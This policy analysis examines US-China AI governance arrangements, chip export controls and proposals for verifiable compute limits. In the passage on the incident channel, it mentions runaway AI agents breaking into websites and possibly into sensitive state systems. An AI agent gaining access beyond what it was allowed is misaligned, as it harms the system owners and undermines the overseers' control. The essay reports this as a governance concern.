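The historical cases give mixed support to the claim that democracies must build institutions before their lead narrows. Intelsat fits it well, because the United States used its early lead to bring in allies on terms that it later revised in their favour. The nuclear cases do not fit it, because the offer made during the monopoly failed and the NPT came into force more than 20 years after the monopoly had ended, when the main rivals were strong enough to bargain and had a common fear. During those 20 years, those rivals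 came close to nuclear war over Cuba.

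## Containment and institutions in practice: what exists and what would survive a narrower lead

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold regular talks about AI. China had founded an AI organisation with countries from four continents, and the United States had signed a supply chain declaration with nine partners. The United Nations had a scientific panel and a forum on AI. The table lists these arrangements, along with the network of government safety institutes and the pacing steps that Amodei proposes.

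| Arrangement | Members | What they agreed to do | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Exchange views and set up the channel | None |
| Shenzhen understanding | United States and China | Keep humans involved in military decisions | None |
| UN panel and global dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Assess the science; discuss policy | None |
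| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founders, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Cooperate on AI and its governance | None announced |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Develop and compare tests | Tests of models that companies supply or publish |
| San Francisco Declaration | United States and nine partners | Protect AI supply chains | Each signer enforces its own rules |
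| Amodei's pacing steps | Companies that volunteer, governments later | Admit evaluators, then coordinate the pace | Evaluators inside companies |

None of these arrangements limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build or obliges a government to admit foreign inspectors. Most could therefore formally remain in place no matter who led in AI. Whether they would still be useful depends on why the members joined.

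### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments described their September agreement in almost the same words. The official Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House version, which differs mainly in using "SI" instead of "AI".

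Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each would have to tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count, and who would handle communication on each side. According to the researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in the same article, if runaway AI agents got into sensitive Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents got into websites in 2026, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

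As of mid-November the channel was not yet working, and senior officials still relied on contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Even a working channel helps only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

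The US-China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's commerce ministry as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism and held a first session in September. Both men are senior enough to make deals, but a breakdown over tariffs could end the AI talks as well. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports that the two governments extended it by only two months. They set the second AI session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's UDN. There seems to be no public account of that session.

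Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Progress on these would benefit both countries, whichever was ahead. Former American officials in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) also think Washington can learn about China's advances and weaknesses from the talks, and that information would be worth more if Chinese models were as good as American ones.

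But a narrower lead could make an American president less willing to use the channel, even as it made the channel more useful. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the discussions.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Bessent announced the understanding in a television interview on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

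The same report raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult because, from the outside, a strike that an officer approved after a two-second glance looks the same as one that a machine ordered alone. To tell them apart, inspectors would need the other side's command records, which no armed force is likely to hand over.

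In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. That promise was easier to believe because neither country gains much by letting a machine start a nuclear war. But in conventional fighting, a side that doesn't require human approval may be able to shoot first. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

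If the two countries' models became equally good, speed might be one of the few advantages left, and both countries would have more reason to remove the human. Without a written text, the understanding would probably not survive that pressure, let alone a war. Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the technological race, in which "we must stay ahead".

### Bodies with wider membership

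The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and limited both to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and publish assessments of existing research, but are not allowed to tell governments what to do. Governments discuss policy in the Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027.

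In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American allies and China voted in favour. The panel could continue without an American lead. It could also give both sides a shared picture of progress, which would help if disagreement about the future is preventing a bargain. But companies decide how much to show the panel's experts, which limits what they can assess.

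China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation will be based there and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, with ten African and 12 Asian states. The announced aims do not include limits on AI or inspections, so members give up little by joining. They may hope for cheap models, training and data centres. If so, the organisation would become more attractive as Chinese AI improved, and a narrower American lead would strengthen it.

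The safety institutes' work is more technical. Their international network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The institutes have run joint tests to find out why evaluators get different results from the same model. In late 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name. They can't compel a foreign company to submit a model.

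Most of the strongest models now come from American companies, several of which give the American and British institutes early access. The institutes can also test Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because the developers publish the weights. If Chinese companies took the lead and kept their best models closed, the network could not test the strongest models unless China joined. Its testing methods would survive, and China could use them too.

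### Amodei's pacing steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei starts with a step that companies can take alone, placing outside evaluators inside their laboratories. This would remain worthwhile even if China overtook the United States, because an American model can be dangerous without being the best. But a company could ask the evaluators to leave unless a law prevented it.

Coordination on the pace of AI development depends directly on democracies' lead, because the time they have for caution shrinks to zero as China catches up. American companies also risk breaking antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow down, and may need the government's permission to do so.

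Amodei leaves cooperation with authoritarian governments until last. This order makes sense for building trust, but time spent on the earlier steps may leave less for this one. China's absence also makes it harder for everyone else to slow down than any other participant's would.

### How allies and middle powers have reacted

A government that wants to keep chips from China also has to decide how far to trust everyone else. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three tiers:

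- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few limits.
- About 120 other countries could import roughly 50,000 advanced processors each by the end of 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that met American security standards. Governments that made agreements with Washington could raise their limits.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none.

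The middle tier included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members, among them Poland, a NATO ally whose neighbour Germany was in the top tier. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect, saying it would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

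Governments that depend on American models also risk losing access to them. In June 2026, foreign nationals lost access to two of Anthropic's models. A country can keep running the chips in its own data centres after a quarrel with Washington, but a model on American servers can become unavailable overnight. The suspension gave allies a reason to pay for domestic models, even if these were worse, and to reconsider open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

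Some middle powers have cooperated with the controls. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exporting American AI chips. The larger effort is Pax Silica, the State Department's partnership on AI supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the partnership's San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. As Tseng (2026) explains in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, the signers want to keep sensitive technologies from "hostile actors" and cooperate in enforcing their own rules. The State Department has proposed five working groups to put this into practice.

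The declaration's signers show that containment only loosely fits a coalition of democracies. Qatar and the Emirates, which signed, are monarchies. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign, though they are home to ASML and TSMC, the two companies whose cooperation matters most. Singapore signed in the same month that Washington began requiring licences for advanced chips going there. Brazil and Indonesia became subject to the same requirement after joining China's organisation, and it gives them little reason to regret joining.

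If the American lead narrowed, Japan and South Korea would still want secure supplies of minerals and a say over the supply chain, so Pax Silica could outlast the lead. Its restrictions on China would be harder to maintain, because each partner would lose sales by refusing Chinese customers and would get less in return as China found other suppliers.

### Beijing's objections

Chinese officials object mainly to being excluded. The day after the San Francisco signing, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity". Tseng quotes her as saying there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". An editorial summarised in China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

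Beijing also objects to dominance as a goal. In September the two presidents agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi then said that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement that China Daily supplied to the Los Angeles Times. By that definition, American policy is unfair. Xi told Trump that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another", a description that suits China because it is behind. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports him as saying that the two countries have more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete.

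Chinese commentators add a practical argument, that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, Asia Times reports.

These statements are partly aimed at countries that resent American controls. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role, but UN bodies have no power to inspect Chinese laboratories, so it gives up little by taking this position. It also has its own restrictions, such as those on rare earths. Still, its complaint about contradictory American behaviour is fair, because Washington signed the declaration and tightened the chip rules within days of asking for cooperation in Shenzhen. Xi went ahead with the meeting anyway, so the controls have not yet stopped the talks.

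### Three designs for something stronger

#### A club that trades chips for safety rules

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries and keep chips from states that would undercut the rules. Countries that joined would get reliable access to chips and models, and in return would test dangerous models, secure their data centres and account for their chips.

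A club of this kind could grow out of Pax Silica, whose members already cover much of the supply chain. But it would need a promise of supply that Washington could not easily withdraw, and Singapore's experience suggests that no such promise exists yet.

The club would start to weaken before China had caught up. Suppose access to the club's chips is worth 100 a year to a member and following the rules costs 30. The member gains by staying until another supplier offers chips worth more than 70 without any rules. Huawei could therefore win over a country that finds the rules expensive with chips that are still worse than Nvidia's. The club could last longer if the rules cost less or if members also valued the rules for keeping them safe.

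#### A jointly owned project

In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a single international organisation that would build the most advanced AI while governments banned such work everywhere else. A less ambitious version would pool the compute of several democracies without a worldwide ban. Forethought's proposal, modelled on Intelsat, is closer to this second version.

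Joint ownership makes some checking easier, because each member's staff work inside the project and can see what it is building. Joint ownership can also survive a change in the balance of power if each member's votes depend on its contribution, as they did in Intelsat. A country whose share fell would lose votes but keep its access to the results.

A project that excluded China would leave China racing against it, but including China would give Chinese staff many of the methods that America now tries to protect, and either government could leave with what it had learned. Private companies built the leading American models, and their investors would want a great deal of money for them. A single project with a worldwide ban on competitors would also hold enormous power, and its members would need a way to stop it from the inside.

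#### A treaty that limits training compute

A compute treaty would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model. Researchers at MIRI proposed one in 2025. Their proposal included a coalition led by the United States and China, limits on some kinds of research, and intrusive verification.

Such a treaty depends least on a lead because it would remove the lead. Once the leader stopped at the limit, a follower four to eight months behind could reach it within the year. The United States would give up its advantage in training, though it could still run more copies of its models. A government would accept this only if it expected to lose the lead anyway or feared what training beyond the limit would produce. China would get much of the equality it asks for but would have to open its data centres to inspection.

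The treaty would also need regular revision. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a fixed limit would allow 36 times as much effective compute after two years, so the parties would have to lower the limit sixfold every year to hold capability steady.

The US government is far from accepting any of this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. Trump has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Chan called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

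### Why verification depends on controlling chips

All three designs need some way to find out whether a country is training a large model in secret. Inspectors can't see an algorithm from outside a building, but large training runs need thousands of chips, and few factories can make them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes a system with three parts:

1. Chips occasionally save a coded fingerprint of the model they are training.
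2. The developer keeps records of each training run, so that inspectors can check whether the fingerprints match a permitted run.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

The first two parts work well for chips on the register. If a forbidden run uses a fraction *f* of them and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one that took part is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the run uses 1 percent of the chips, examining 300 gives a 95 percent chance. But inspectors cannot detect a run on unregistered chips however many registered ones they examine, so the system depends on how complete the register is.

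A rough calculation shows how complete the register would have to be. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed for 100 days performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ calculations, so a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, an illustrative limit, would need about 29,000 of them. ChinaTalk's estimates of Chinese compute range from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, and the gap between the low and high estimates is enough for about 100 such runs at once. If the parties lowered the limit sixfold a year to keep up with better algorithms, after three years a forbidden run would need only about 134 chips, which would fit into 17 ordinary servers.

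#### The shared bottleneck

Containment and verification rely on the same few companies. A government that can stop TSMC from making chips for China can also require it to report every chip it makes. If the government can trace smuggled processors to enforce a ban, it can use the same tracing to complete a register of chips. Because China depends on foreign memory and each AI chip needs a known amount of it, outsiders can estimate Huawei's output without Huawei's cooperation. They will lose this method when Chinese companies can supply the memory themselves.

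Export controls and treaty verification both become weaker as China makes more of its own chips. When a chip is made in China with Chinese machines and memory, Washington has no inputs to withhold and no sales record to consult. Domestic chips already made up about a third of China's compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, and their share of new purchases is rising. If containment speeds up Chinese production, as its critics claim, it also makes a later treaty harder to verify. Letting China buy foreign chips would keep more of its chips traceable, but it would also give China more compute.

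American monitoring features inside the chips can't easily solve this. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking devices and "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. A Chinese official has good reason to worry that hardware that sends data to an inspector could also send it to American intelligence or switch itself off. Both governments would have to examine the design, and perhaps build the monitoring devices together.

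China could instead let inspectors count chips as they leave its own factories. Verification could then survive the loss of American control over the supply chain. Satellite images, electricity records and interviews with staff could help to find large undeclared sites. But the chips that China had made or smuggled in before the inspectors arrived would still be hard to count, and that stock grows every year, so a register begun in 2027 would miss fewer chips than one begun in 2032.

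### What should come first

#### Containment first

People who want containment to come first argue that a government needs something valuable to offer before it can bargain. China will value an offer of chips if it can't get enough of them, and a large lead gives American companies time to test their models before any agreement exists. Recent diplomacy modestly supports this argument. Xi kept talking while Washington tightened the controls, and Chan links Trump's willingness to talk to his belief that America is ahead. Bessent adds a defensive reason, since he considers Chinese models dangerous and thinks leading American laboratories provide the best protection against them.

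Even if all this is right, containment can make the agreement it is meant to produce harder to reach. Chips become harder to trace as China builds its own, and the US government has not said how large a lead would be enough for it to stop and negotiate. By the time it decided it was far enough ahead, there might be no reliable way to check whether China was keeping its promises.

#### Institutions first

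The governments could instead agree on definitions, registers and inspections first, while most advanced chips still come from a few known factories. These take years to develop, because inspectors need training and both militaries need to learn which warnings they can believe. The governments could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident, which requires no disarmament and no trust in each other's intentions.

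Beijing may have little reason to accept real inspections while it expects to catch up. It could join talks and sign general statements while keeping its laboratories closed to inspectors. Those statements would mostly restrain American companies, because journalists, courts and former employees are more likely to expose them if they break a promise. Removing chip controls to show good faith would make this worse, since Washington could not take back chips already sold. An early agreement without checks might even persuade voters that their government had dealt with the problem.

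#### Both together

A combined strategy would keep the controls but offer to relax some of them in exchange for specific steps that inspectors could confirm. For example, China might register its large data centres in return for more compute. Renting chips suits this trade better than selling them, because the cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses and can end the contract if the customer breaks the terms. Washington could therefore license some Chinese customers under its new remote-access rule if they accept monitoring.

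Current American policy includes both elements but does not connect them. Bessent treats the race and the military understanding as "very different" matters, and the US government has not publicly said what China would have to do to get a chip control lifted. Chinese officials can therefore reasonably assume that the controls are permanent and plan to do without American chips.

Connecting the two would still be difficult. China turned away H200 chips that it could have owned, so it may be even less interested in renting chips that are monitored. Each time Washington relaxed controls, it would also give up some of the advantage that made its offer attractive. If it added new restrictions, China would have less reason to believe its next promise. To succeed, Washington would have to relax controls when China complied, even if Congress objected, and keep its terms steady for years, although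 its chip policy changed direction several times in 2025 alone.
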